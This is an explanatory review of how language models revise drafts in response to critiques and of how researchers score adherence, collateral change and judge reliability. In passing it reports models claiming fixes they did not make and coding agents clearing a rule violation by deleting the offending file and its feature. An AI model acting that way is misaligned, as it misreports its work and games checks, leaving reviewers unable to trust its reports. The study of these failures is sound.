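# Ignored, partially applied and over-applied critiques in model revisions

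## What a critique asks of a revision and how the revision can fail

In critique-guided revision, a common way of working with language models, a model receives a draft and written comments on it, then produces a new version. The draft can be an essay, a research report, an answer to a question or a piece of software. The comments make up the critique, each separate problem or request in them is a point, and the new version is the revision. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, write the process as four items: an instruction *x*, an initial response *y*₀, a critique *c* and a revised response *y*₁. In longer exchanges, *y*₁ becomes the next draft and the cycle repeats.

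The draft may come from a person who wants help with an essay, or from the same model that later revises it. The critique may come from a user, a subject expert, a second model, the revising model itself, or a software tool's error messages. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys these sources and points out that self-critique works badly when the critic shares the blind spots that produced the error. Software tools do not share those blind spots, but a model can still trace an accurate error message to the wrong cause.

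Critiques also differ in how much information they contain. For its experiments, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) had a model write three versions of each comment. One supplied the correction, one named the problem without correcting it, and one stated only that the answer was wrong. A less informative comment leaves the reviser more to work out and makes it harder for anyone else to judge whether the revision followed it.

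Mistakes in revisions can carry over into later models because developers use revisions as training data. Kim and colleagues pair revisions with their drafts and train the model to prefer the revision. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, had a coding agent repair generated websites in response to critiques from users and other agents. They then wrote the repairs into the record of how the original model had built each site and trained models on the altered records. If a repair doesn't fix the fault that the critique identified, the training example still contains that fault but is labelled as the better version. Tayal and colleagues warn of the opposite danger too, that a model trained on critiques and the resulting revisions may learn to follow any comment, including a wrong one.

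Coding agents, which edit files and run commands with little supervision, put revisions straight into use. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe proposal, feedback and revision as the dominant pattern of agent use today. In software projects, this loop often runs through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers comment on before the project accepts them. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people who deal with agents' pull requests often steer the agent instead of reviewing the code independently, so the result depends heavily on whether the agent does what the comments ask. This also matters to the much larger group of people who use AI for writing. In Harvard's summary of research on ChatGPT use, writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages, and about two thirds of those involve existing text.

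### A draft with three faults and one false complaint

An invented example helps to tell the failures apart. A model has to summarise a clinical trial. The trial report, which the model has in front of it, gives the facts: 200 patients took part, the researchers followed them for 12 months, relapse fell from 40% to 30% with the drug, and side effects were mild. The draft reads:

> A trial of 200 patients found that the drug reduced relapse. Relapse fell from 40% to 30%, a 10% reduction. Side effects were mild. In this trial of 200 patients, the drug reduced relapse.

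A critic sends back four comments:

1. A fall from 40% to 30% is not a 10% reduction. Write 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms.
2. Add the follow-up time.
3. The last sentence repeats the first. Cut it.
4. The trial had 2,000 patients, not 200.

The comment on the percentage is right. Subtraction gives 40 − 30 = 10 percentage points, and dividing that fall by the starting rate gives 10/40, or 25%. The requests for the follow-up time and for the cut are also valid. The comment on the number of patients is false, and the trial report shows as much. A sound revision therefore makes three small changes and leaves the number alone:

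> A trial of 200 patients with 12 months of follow-up found that the drug reduced relapse from 40% to 30%. Side effects were mild.

Ideally, the model would add a note telling the critic that the report gives 200 patients. Without the report, the model would have no good way to tell the false comment from the valid ones.

### When valid points go unmet

Adherence is how fully a revision carries out the valid points of the critique. It is zero when the model returns its output unchanged, which in the example would be the draft above. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, list this among three recurring failures they saw when models received corrections to their reasoning, and Yen and colleagues found some coding models resubmitting failed programs unchanged. This failure is the easiest to detect, because comparing the two texts is enough.

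A cosmetic edit is harder to catch. The wording or form changes and the flagged problem stays:

> A trial in 200 patients showed that the drug lowered relapse. Relapse dropped from 40% to 30%, a reduction of 10%. Side effects were mild. Among the 200 patients in this trial, the drug lowered relapse.

The revision changes three of the draft's four sentences but fixes none of its faults. Yen and colleagues describe a real case in which a model playing a strength coach for women rightly refused to train a user who played on a men's netball team. The grading criteria required the refusal to give the user's gender explicitly as the reason. The model kept rewording the refusal but cited the team each time, and it failed that criterion on all five attempts.

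Models usually send a message along with the revision, and the message can be wrong. A claimed fix is a statement by the model that it made a change which the revision does not contain. Suppose the model reports that it has corrected the percentage, added the follow-up time and cut the repeated sentence, and then supplies this:

> A trial of 200 patients found that the drug reduced relapse from 40% to 30%. Side effects were mild.

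Two of the three statements are true. The follow-up time is missing, and a critic who reads the message and skims the text will probably not notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this a "superficial fix" in their instructions to human raters, giving the example of a model that says it has made the tone more formal but has not changed it. Software engineers have a broader term, message-code inconsistency, for a description that does not match the change it accompanies. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) applies the term to coding agents, which use descriptions to tell reviewers the purpose and scope of a change.

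Partial correction covers two situations. A revision may resolve some valid points and leave others, or it may resolve a single point only in part. This one does both:

> A trial of 200 patients with several months of follow-up found that the drug reduced relapse. Relapse fell from 40% to 30%, a 10-percentage-point reduction. Side effects were mild. In this trial of 200 patients, the drug reduced relapse.

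The percentage is right, the repetition remains, and "several months" gives a rough length for the follow-up but not the exact figure. Scoring rules differ on whether that last change deserves any credit, so two studies can give different marks to the same revision.

### When the critic is wrong

A mistaken critique, or a mistaken point within a sound one, calls something wrong which is right, or proposes a wrong correction. The failure lies in obeying it:

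> A trial of 2,000 patients with 12 months of follow-up found that the drug reduced relapse from 40% to 30%. Side effects were mild.

Someone who checks this text only against the critique will find all four requests carried out and rate it above the sound revision, which carried out three. Only a comparison with the trial report exposes the error. An adherence score therefore has to count only valid points, and someone has to establish which points are valid before scoring starts. A model that rejected every comment would also fail, because it would keep the right number of patients but leave the wrong percentage uncorrected.

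### When the revision changes something else

Collateral change is any difference between draft and revision, harmful or not, that no point in the critique asked for or required. If a critic corrects a figure in one sentence and the same figure recurs three paragraphs later, the reviser has to change both. The second change is not collateral, because the correction required it even though the critic didn't mention it.

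Over-editing means changing more of the draft than the requested fix needs, even when the result is correct:

> Researchers followed 200 patients for 12 months to learn whether the drug reduces relapse. The drug helped, with 30% of patients relapsing instead of 40%, a relative reduction of 25%. Those who took it reported only mild side effects.

This revision addresses all three valid points, gives the right number of patients and loses no facts, but it keeps hardly a phrase of the draft, so the critic has to check every sentence again. This is over-editing, a term from work on program repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, define it as a repair that works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In their example, one model wrote 60 new lines to fix a bug that needed one changed line. Larger changes take longer to review, can erase design choices that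 the original programmer made for unstated reasons, and may break things that the tests do not cover. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes the same problem, in which models regenerate large parts of a program instead of correcting the faulty part. How much change is too much depends on the request, and a critic who asks for a livelier style throughout is asking for a rewrite.

With regression the collateral change does damage: it makes worse something that was right before.

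> A trial of 200 patients followed for 12 months found that the drug reduced relapse from 40% to 30%.

The model has dealt with every valid point but dropped the sentence on side effects. A revision can also regress by introducing a new error. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) shows a student essay on self-driving cars in which "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason for caution.

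In the most awkward cases, the model satisfies the critique by damaging the work. The coding agents tested in *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) often cleared a rule violation by deleting the newly added file that contained it, which also removed the feature. In the trial summary, a model could get rid of the false "10% reduction" by deleting the whole sentence about relapse rates. A critic who checks only for the offending phrase would find no problem.

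### Two separate axes

Adherence and collateral change are separate measures, so a revision can do well on one and badly on the other. The partial correction above leaves out most of the changes the critic requested but keeps everything the draft had right. The regression makes every valid change the critic requested but drops a safety finding. A single overall grade might well rate the two similarly, although they need different fixes. The partial correction needs another round of comments, while the regression needs the missing sentence restored, which nobody may think to request because the sentence was never in dispute.

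In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measure each axis separately for agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Their incorporation rate is the share of requested points that the revision fully satisfies. Their break rate is the share of requirements met by the draft that the revision meets less well or not at all. Both rates were high, so the agents made most of the requested edits but also damaged other content. Choi and colleagues similarly use logic puzzles to count the flagged cells that a model corrects separately from the correct cells that it leaves correct.

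The difference between the two axes is clearest when there is nothing to fix. Wynter included some code changes that had no defects and asked agents to review them and fix any problems they found. Adherence has no meaning in these cases because there are no valid points to follow, but agents working without an outside checker usually edited the code anyway. A revision can also fail on both axes. In another case from Yen and colleagues, an assistant that advised people on side jobs should have declined an off-topic question about painting and AI. When told this, the model kept answering and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions.

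Over-editing and regression are both forms of collateral change, but they need different measurements. Over-editing is measured by the amount of unrequested change, which determines how much a reader must recheck, and regression by how much worse the revision made the text. The over-edited trial summary changed a great deal without harm, while the regression came from deleting one important sentence.

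Following a mistaken point doesn't fit well on either axis. Adherence counts only valid points, and strictly speaking the change is not collateral, because it follows a point in the critique. A break rate would still count it if someone had listed "200 patients" among the things the draft got right.

### What a right answer leaves open

Checking whether the final text is correct is enough for some purposes, but it does not show that the model used the critique. A capable model may spot the fault unaided on a second reading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and asked models to improve them with and without feedback, and their stronger model repaired 86% of the errors with no feedback. Most models asked to polish the trial summary would probably notice that a fall from 40% to 30% is not a 10% reduction, even if no critic had said so. Choi and colleagues make a related objection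 to studies that look only at final answers, since a model may have written a fresh response that happens to be right. Studies therefore need a comparison group that revises without the critique, because only the difference between the groups can count as an effect of the critique.

A revision may also follow the critique exactly and be no better than the draft, or worse. The critique may be mistaken, as with the 2,000 patients, or the fix may cause a new problem. Yen and colleagues found revisions that satisfied every item of feedback but still failed the task because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. Kim and colleagues therefore ask a model judge, a language model that scores revisions, to rate separately whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed it and whether the targeted aspect improved.

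They add that a critique can be valid and easy to follow but still concern something minor. If the critic of the trial summary had only asked the model to remove the repeated sentence, the model could have complied fully and still left the summary reporting a 10% reduction that never happened.

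## How people and model judges score whether each point was addressed

The partly corrected trial summary fixed the percentage, gave the follow-up time only as "several months" and kept the repeated sentence. This revision could receive a failing grade, a score of one third or a score of one half, depending on how a study records its verdicts. Researchers use four main designs.

### Four ways to score one revision

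The simplest design is a single yes or no for the whole revision. Under a strict rule, the summary fails, and so would the untouched draft. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their human raters a rule of this kind. Raters had to answer "no" if the revision ignored the feedback, carried out only one of two requests, announced a change without making it, or fixed the problem but severely broke something else important. The score doesn't distinguish between these very different failures, and it doesn't reflect less severe damage.

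Scoring each point separately shows which requests the model met. The summary gets a yes for the percentage and a no for the repetition, but the scorer has to decide whether "several months" is specific enough for the follow-up time. A strict scorer would count one point of three as addressed, and a lenient scorer would count two. The score also depends on how the scorer divides the critique. "Correct the percentage and add the follow-up time" could be one point or two, so a revision that does half of it scores either 0% or 50%. Unless the points are weighted, correcting a false statistic counts the same as removing a repeated sentence.

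Three-level grading gives 0 for an absent change, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. The summary then averages (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50%, the same as a revision that half-fixed all three problems. Chen and colleagues grade reports on these three levels, but their incorporation rate counts only full marks, so the summary would score 33%. Any drop in score counts as a break, so a judge that gives an unchanged passage full marks the first time and partial marks the next can record a break that never happened.

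People and model judges also agree less when the scale includes a middle grade. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a collection of research questions with checklists for grading the answers, compared human and model verdicts using macro F1, a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Scores were 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. Some of that drop occurs because three options leave more room for disagreement than two.

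In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two revisions and picks the better one or declares a tie. A revision can win without addressing any of the points if the other is worse in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their pairwise judge the conversation and the two answers, but not the user's feedback, and prompted it to consider accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and tone. Whether an answer fixed the fault the user raised therefore affects the result only if the judge detects that fault without the feedback.

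### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a model judge can be trusted, researchers usually have people score some of the same cases and count how often the two agree. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two scorers who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa adjusts raw agreement for chance agreement, which depends on how often each scorer gives each verdict. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour, a judge and human raters agreed on 86.7% of cases with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. If a judge and a rater each pass 90 of 100 revisions and agree on 86, chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement.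 Kappa is then only (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.22, although raw agreement is nearly the same as in *EUDAIMONIA*.

A judge's kappa may be low because people disagree about the same cases, not because the judge is bad. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how models respond when users disagree with them. The judge and a human expert had a kappa of 0.52 on whether the model kept or changed its claim, but two human experts reached only 0.54. Agreement tends to be higher on narrower questions. *MemUse* (2026) asked whether a chatbot's reply showed memory of an earlier topic, and the judge's kappa was 0.43 with one human annotator and 0.21 with another. These figures rose to 0.62 and 0.65 when the question was whether the reply stated a particular fact.

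### Revisions with and without the feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues set out to explain an earlier finding that answers written from scratch scored better than answers that used complaints from real chats. The earlier work had used automatic comparisons to test whether such complaints help models improve their answers, and its result meant that either the feedback was useless or the scoring was wrong.

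They began with errors they already knew how to correct. They took 500 difficult user queries, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then planted four kinds of error, one at a time: it swapped cause and effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. People checked 64 of the 2,000 flawed answers this produced and found that 92% were clearly wrong. The same method worked on only 59% of a sample of creative writing, so the main results exclude it.

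The other half of the study used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. One model picked out messages in which users objected to an answer, and a second removed objections that reflected personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. There was no answer key for these complaints because nobody had planted the errors.

Two models, a large one (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B), then revised every flawed answer twice, once with the feedback and once with only a request to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and each revision and decided whether the revision had resolved the issue. By this measure, the feedback helped in all four settings.

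| Errors and reviser | Resolved with feedback | Resolved without | Cases resolved only with feedback | Pairwise judge chose the resolved version | Chose the unresolved version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, small | 80.8% | 49.2% | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, large | 89% | 70% | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, small | 53% | 26% | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

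(For the small reviser on planted errors, the paper's main text gives 77.9% and 42.7% instead, a discrepancy that does not change the direction of the result.)

The pairwise results show the opposite pattern. Across all the planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the large reviser's unaided version in 37.8% of pairs and the version written with feedback in 27.2%. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because both versions often fixed the error and the unaided one may have improved something else. The researchers therefore isolated the cases in which only the version written with feedback resolved the issue, so any other choice is an error. In these cases, shown in the right-hand columns of the table, the judge chose the unresolved version almost twice as often as the resolved one with real complaints and the large reviser.

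The reliability of these figures depends on the verdicts that selected the cases. Human annotators checked a sample of those verdicts and had a kappa of 0.81 with the judge on 94 planted cases, but only 0.24 on 63 real ones. Real complaints are often vague, which makes a fix harder to recognise. The instructions also required human raters to fail a partial fix, while the judge gave a score from 1 to 5 and then a separate true or false, with no rule for partial fixes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report how well two humans agreed on the real cases, so it's unclear how much of the lower agreement is due to errors by the judge. The unaided version may have been fine in some of the 215 real cases, so the 34% figure is much weaker evidence than the 54.6% from planted errors.

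Even the 54.6% may slightly understate the judge's performance, because selecting rare cases also picks up scoring mistakes. The large reviser fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 planted errors unaided. If the scoring judge had wrongly failed 3% of those fixes, about 50 of the 205 selected cases would be pairs in which both versions were right. The same error rate would mislabel only about 30 of the small reviser's 574 cases. This could explain part of the gap between the two revisers, but hardly all of it.

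### Do judges miss what they could not have fixed?

The researchers' explanation is that a model is bad at judging errors it cannot repair by itself. The judge would therefore be least reliable on these errors, where feedback is most valuable.

To test this, they had the large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, judge pairs that the small reviser had written. In each pair, only the feedback-informed version fixed the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right version 87.7% of the time when it had earlier fixed the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. Another comparison fits the same pattern, with Qwen3-8B picking the right version in 67.6% of its own hard cases, against about 81% for the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro.

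Older studies found something similar in tasks other than revision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), no judge exceeded 70% accuracy on graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 50%. *LiveBench* (2024) reported that a judge made errors on hard mathematics and logic puzzles, but noted that a judge given the correct answer does not have this difficulty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well with people on the planted errors when it had feedback containing the solution, but it did poorly in the pairwise test without that feedback. It could evidently recognise a fix once it knew what to look for. It could also spot most of the errors without help if nothing else in the text had changed, preferring the original answer to its corrupted copy in 97% to 99% of pairs. Even if all of its misses had been among the 205 hard cases, it would have recognised the correct text in more than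 three quarters of them, far above 54.6%.

The explanation is probably right in part. Some errors are hard both to repair and to judge, and the 15-point gap doesn't establish that one inability causes the other. But much of the failure seems to come from comparing two long answers that differ in dozens of ways, only one of which is the error. Human annotators struggled with this too. The researchers abandoned manual pairwise comparisons after a small trial because the answers were too long and the topics too varied for people to track small details.

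### Style, length and a model's own writing

A reviser asked only to improve a text will often tidy its layout and wording. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify the changes in each revision, and changes to facts, completeness and logic made up a larger share when the reviser had feedback. They then took revisions made without feedback that still contained the planted error and revised them again, once with the feedback and once without. The judge preferred the version revised twice without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it 34.2% of the time, apparently giving more weight to a second round of polish than to a correct answer.

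Direct tests of style support this reading. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with features such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. This effect was much larger than any preference for longer answers, and the order of the answers hardly mattered. In the older research reviewed in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, pairwise judges reacted to order, rewarded length and favoured their own writing. Model judges don't always prefer longer texts, however. The model reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) preferred research papers written by models, although these were shorter than the human ones.

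Evidence that models favour their own output is mixed, and much of it concerns critiques rather than revisions. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that a model rated model-written feedback higher than people did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than people did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own model family by only 2.6 and 3.8 percentage points. The closest evidence on revision comes from *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), in which models increasingly overrated their own text as they refined it, while its fluency improved but its quality did not. This bias cannot explain the pairwise failures in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, however, because the same model wrote both versions in every pair.

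Labeling a text as revised may affect its score. *BiasScope* (2026) uses the term refinement-aware bias for a judge that rates identical text differently when told that someone has polished it. A survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), described research on this bias as limited. The bias could affect yes/no scoring, where the judge's prompt often labels the text as a revision. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, both versions carried that label, so the bias might have raised both resolution rates but should not have created the difference between them.

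### Listing each request and quoting the evidence

Many of these problems arise because the judge forms one overall impression. The procedure that Yen and colleagues used for their feedback experiments breaks the judgment into small steps. The annotator is a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It sees the task, the grading criteria, the earlier attempts with their feedback, the new attempt and a line-by-line comparison of the last two attempts. It does not see which model wrote the revision or whether the revision passed. For each revision, the annotator does the following:

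1. It lists every change that the feedback requests.
2. It labels each request as valid, open to interpretation, unclear or invalid. A failed test that contradicts the task would be invalid.
3. It records whether the new attempt satisfies the request fully, partly or not at all, and copies out the words that support the verdict.

The researchers then drop the invalid requests and sort the revisions into three groups. A revision "addresses all" of the feedback if it fully satisfies every remaining request, "addresses some" if it at least partly satisfies one, and is "unhelpful" if it satisfies none.

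Labelling validity matters in practice, because 131 of the 1,035 annotated revisions responded to feedback that contained no valid request. The middle group is very broad, though. It would include both the partly corrected trial summary and a version that only added "several months". A request also counts as satisfied if the previous attempt had already met it, so some revisions get credit for requests they did nothing about.

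All 2,029 quotations appeared word for word in the revisions, so none of the quoted evidence was invented. An annotator could still misread a quotation, for example by accurately quoting "several months" and wrongly concluding that the summary now gives the follow-up time.

A second model, Claude Sonnet, independently annotated 165 of the revisions. The two annotators assigned the same group to 80% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. On the hardest benchmark, which requires models to apply specialist rules, kappa fell to 0.53. Some of that disagreement may have arisen because the critic asked probing questions instead of giving instructions, so the annotators had to infer the requested change from each question. Claude Opus settled the disputed labels in a third pass, which did not change the study's conclusions.

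Yen and colleagues acknowledge that no person labelled any of these revisions. Both annotators are models from one company, so they may share the same misreadings. Three of the models under test were also Claude models, and hiding the models' names helps only if the annotator cannot recognise their style. The researchers also revised the instructions wherever the two annotators disagreed during a trial run, which may have raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the scoring rules for a set of summaries made model judges agree more with one another but brought them no closer to human experts. The kappa of 0.73 shows that the two models can apply the procedure consistently, but it is still unknown how often a careful person would reach the same verdict.

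### Checking only the breaks that a judge found

Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, by hand. The judge scores the draft and the revision separately on each line of a checklist. The researchers drew 30 checklist lines that the judge had marked as satisfied in the draft and broken in the revision, which gave 30 verdicts on drafts and 30 on revisions. Two of the researchers recorded whether they agreed with each verdict, with half credit for partial agreement. Agreement was 95.0% for the drafts and 96.7% for the revisions.

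If the judge mistook paraphrases for losses, agreement should have been much lower on the revisions than on the drafts. It wasn't, which suggests that most of the reported breaks were real.

However, the sample included no lines that the judge had marked as preserved, so it could not reveal breaks that the judge had missed. A judge that flagged only the most obvious losses would do very well on this check. For example, if a draft satisfies 20 lines and the judge finds 5 of them broken in the revision, the break rate is 25%. If the judge missed losses in 2 of the other 15, the true rate is 35%. The human check also left out requests that the judge had marked as fulfilled, so the study's high incorporation rates depend on unchecked verdicts. Nor did it cover the separate prompt used to judge whether the agent had complied with requests about format.

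The two researchers also knew the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of whether models can predict a user's next edit request, avoided both weaknesses. Its human annotator scored 50 predictions that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without seeing the verdicts. The annotator and the judge agreed on 93 of the 100 (kappa 0.86). *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends also reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects on each checklist item. For revisions, that would separate cases where the judge reports a break that isn't there from cases where it misses a real one.

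The choice of judge also matters. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports on ResearcherBench, one of the three question sets that Chen and colleagues use. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of checklist verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was highest (0.65) for the weakest of three report-writing systems and lowest (0.40) for the strongest. If the same holds for revisions, verdicts on individual points will be least certain for the best revisers, whose remaining faults are the hardest to see.

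## How unrequested change is measured

Checking a revision against each point of a critique shows what the model fixed, but not what else it changed. The simplest way to find out is to count the differences between the draft and the revision. But this count gives every difference equal weight, including those the critic asked for, and most other metrics are attempts to correct for this.

### Counting edits

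The usual count is the Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The sequence can consist of characters or of tokens, which are words in prose and names, operators and punctuation marks in code. A program finds the distance by comparing longer and longer opening stretches of the two texts. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i units of the draft and the first j units of the revision, then

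D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two latest units match and 1 if they don't. The three options are to delete a unit, to insert one, and to keep or replace one.

The measured size of an edit depends on the unit counted. Changing "200" to "2,000" takes two character insertions but only one word substitution. Zhu and colleagues count tokens in code because otherwise renaming a variable with a long name would count as a larger change than renaming one with a short name.

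Longer texts leave room for more edits, so researchers usually divide the distance by a length. The result stays between 0 and 1 if they divide by the length of the longer text, but can exceed 1 if they divide by the length of the draft. Suppose a revision keeps all 100 words of a draft and adds 100 new ones. The distance is 100, which gives 0.5 when divided by the revision's length and 1.0 when divided by the draft's. Dividing by the draft's length would also give 1.0 if the model had replaced each of the 100 words with a different one.

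Neither version of the distance measures how much the meaning changes. The draft of the trial summary has 34 words and reports that relapse fell from 40% to 30%. If a model changes "30%" to "10%", that one-character edit triples the drug's apparent effect, but the distance is only one word in 34, or 0.03. If the model moves "Side effects were mild" to the start of the summary, no fact changes, but the distance is eight words (four deletions and four insertions), or 0.24.

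### Metrics from text editing

Researchers who worked on text editing before chatbots became common mostly compared a system's output with edits that people had written. SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016 for text simplification, compares three texts: the input, the output and one or more human reference versions. It scores separately the words that the system added, kept and deleted:

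SARI = (F_add + F_keep + F_delete) / 3

Each F is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the system's operations that the reference also contains, and recall R is the share of the reference's operations that the system carried out. The full metric also averages over longer word sequences, but single words are enough to show how it works.

Say the input is "a 10% reduction" and the reference is "a 25% reduction". An output identical to the reference scores 100%. "A relative reduction of 25%" is just as correct, but the reference contains only one of its three added words, so precision for additions is 1/3, F_add is 0.5 and SARI is 83%. Returning the input unchanged scores zero for additions and deletions. It keeps the two words that the reference keeps, but also "10%", which the reference drops, so F_keep is 0.8 and SARI is 27%.

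That last score is typical. *EDITEVAL* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) assembled ten test sets for seven editing tasks, including correcting grammar, simplifying sentences and updating facts. Copying the input earned between 21 and 34 points out of 100 on SARI. On GLEU, a metric from grammar correction, copying did better than all eight models on three of the sets. On one of these, a test of fluency, copying scored 86.0 and the best model scored 85.2. GLEU deducts points when the reference changes a word and the output does not, so a system loses little by leaving a text unchanged when it needs few corrections.

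The models in that comparison, such as GPT-3, are now several generations old, but the problem with the metrics remains. Scores from BLEU and ROUGE, two popular families of word-overlap metrics, were also negatively correlated with each other. The main weakness of these metrics for measuring collateral change is that they combine different failures into one number. An output can get a lower score because it missed the requested edit, damaged something else, or made a good edit in different words from the reference.

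In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) measured preservation separately, without reference edits. Their system, also called RARR, searches the web for evidence about a text's claims and edits the text where the evidence disagrees, so the evidence serves as the critique. In one example, a passage says that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The system finds an article that gives about two hours and replaces only the figure.

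They score the result for attribution, the share of its sentences that the evidence fully supports, and for preservation:

preservation = intent × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Here x is the original, y is the revision, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance in characters. Intent is 1 if human raters say that the revision completely preserves the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution A and preservation P, 2AP / (A + P). Without P, a system could get a perfect score by replacing the text with a copy of a web page, since that page would fully support the copy.

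This method works for almost any text because nobody has to write a reference edit. But the preservation score also falls with each correction the evidence requires, so a passage with many errors cannot score well on both measures. The formula suits texts that need only a few small repairs.

### Distance beyond a known repair

Subtracting the change that the repair required solves this problem, provided that someone knows how much change that was. Zhu and colleagues know because they plant the bugs. They take a working program, introduce one or two small faults and keep the result only if it fails the program's tests. Undoing the faults is the gold repair. For a faulty program C, a gold repair G and a model's repair M, the excess distance is

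E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where d is the token distance divided by the length of the longer program. Say a function has 100 tokens, one of them wrong. The gold repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model's repair replaces 21 tokens, its distance is 0.21 and its excess is 0.20.

Half of the gold repairs change a single token and none touches more than two lines, so nearly all of a large distance is excess. The researchers strip out comments and formatting before they compare programs, so re-indenting a function doesn't count as a change, but neither does filling it with new comments. They calculate excess mainly for repairs that pass the tests, because a model that changed nothing would otherwise score well.

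A short edit can still make code harder to follow, for example by adding a condition inside a loop. The researchers therefore also report added cognitive complexity, which is the cognitive complexity score of the model's repair minus that of the gold repair. The score rises with branches and nesting.

To test both measures, Zhu and colleagues recruited three software developers to compare 100 pairs of repairs. The developers had five to ten years of experience and were acquaintances from outside the research group. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same program and passed its tests. Without seeing the models' names or the scores, the developers chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original.

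| Question | Excess distance matched the majority | Kappa | Added complexity matched the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to review | 94.8% | 0.90 | 72.7% | 0.46 |
| More faithful to the original | 96.9% | 0.94 | 69.2% | 0.39 |

These percentages exclude pairs on which the developers had no majority preference and, for complexity, pairs with equal scores. The developers agreed with one another in 84% of pairwise comparisons about ease of review and 92% about faithfulness. The metric's higher figures don't mean that it is more reliable than a developer's judgment, because they cover only pairs with a majority preference, and a majority's judgment is more consistent than one person's.

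This is strong evidence that excess distance ranks small Python repairs much as developers would, but it does not establish how large an excess has to be before a repair counts as over-edited. A separate check is more useful for that. One annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess, found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid fixes that differed from the gold one, and could not decide on 4.

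Excess can also be negative, because undoing the planted fault is not always the shortest way to pass the tests. Among correct repairs in a later training experiment, 8.5% changed fewer tokens than the gold repair. Some of these may be neater fixes, while others may have left in place one of several planted faults that the tests didn't catch.

The researchers found that CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs, could favour the larger edit. In two cases, one model made a small repair but renamed some nearby variables, while another rewrote whole statements. The rewrite scored as closer to the faulty program because it kept long runs of the original text, whereas each new name interrupted a matching run. Counting changed lines or comparing the programs' syntax trees, however, gave results that correlated with excess distance at about 0.91.

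### Losses on a checklist

A research report has no gold repair, since nobody can list all the acceptable ways to add a missing topic. Chen and colleagues use the break rate instead. If sᵢ is the judge's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 for requirement i on the checklist, then

break rate = (number of requirements with sᵢ(draft) > 0 and sᵢ(revision) < sᵢ(draft)) / (number with sᵢ(draft) > 0)

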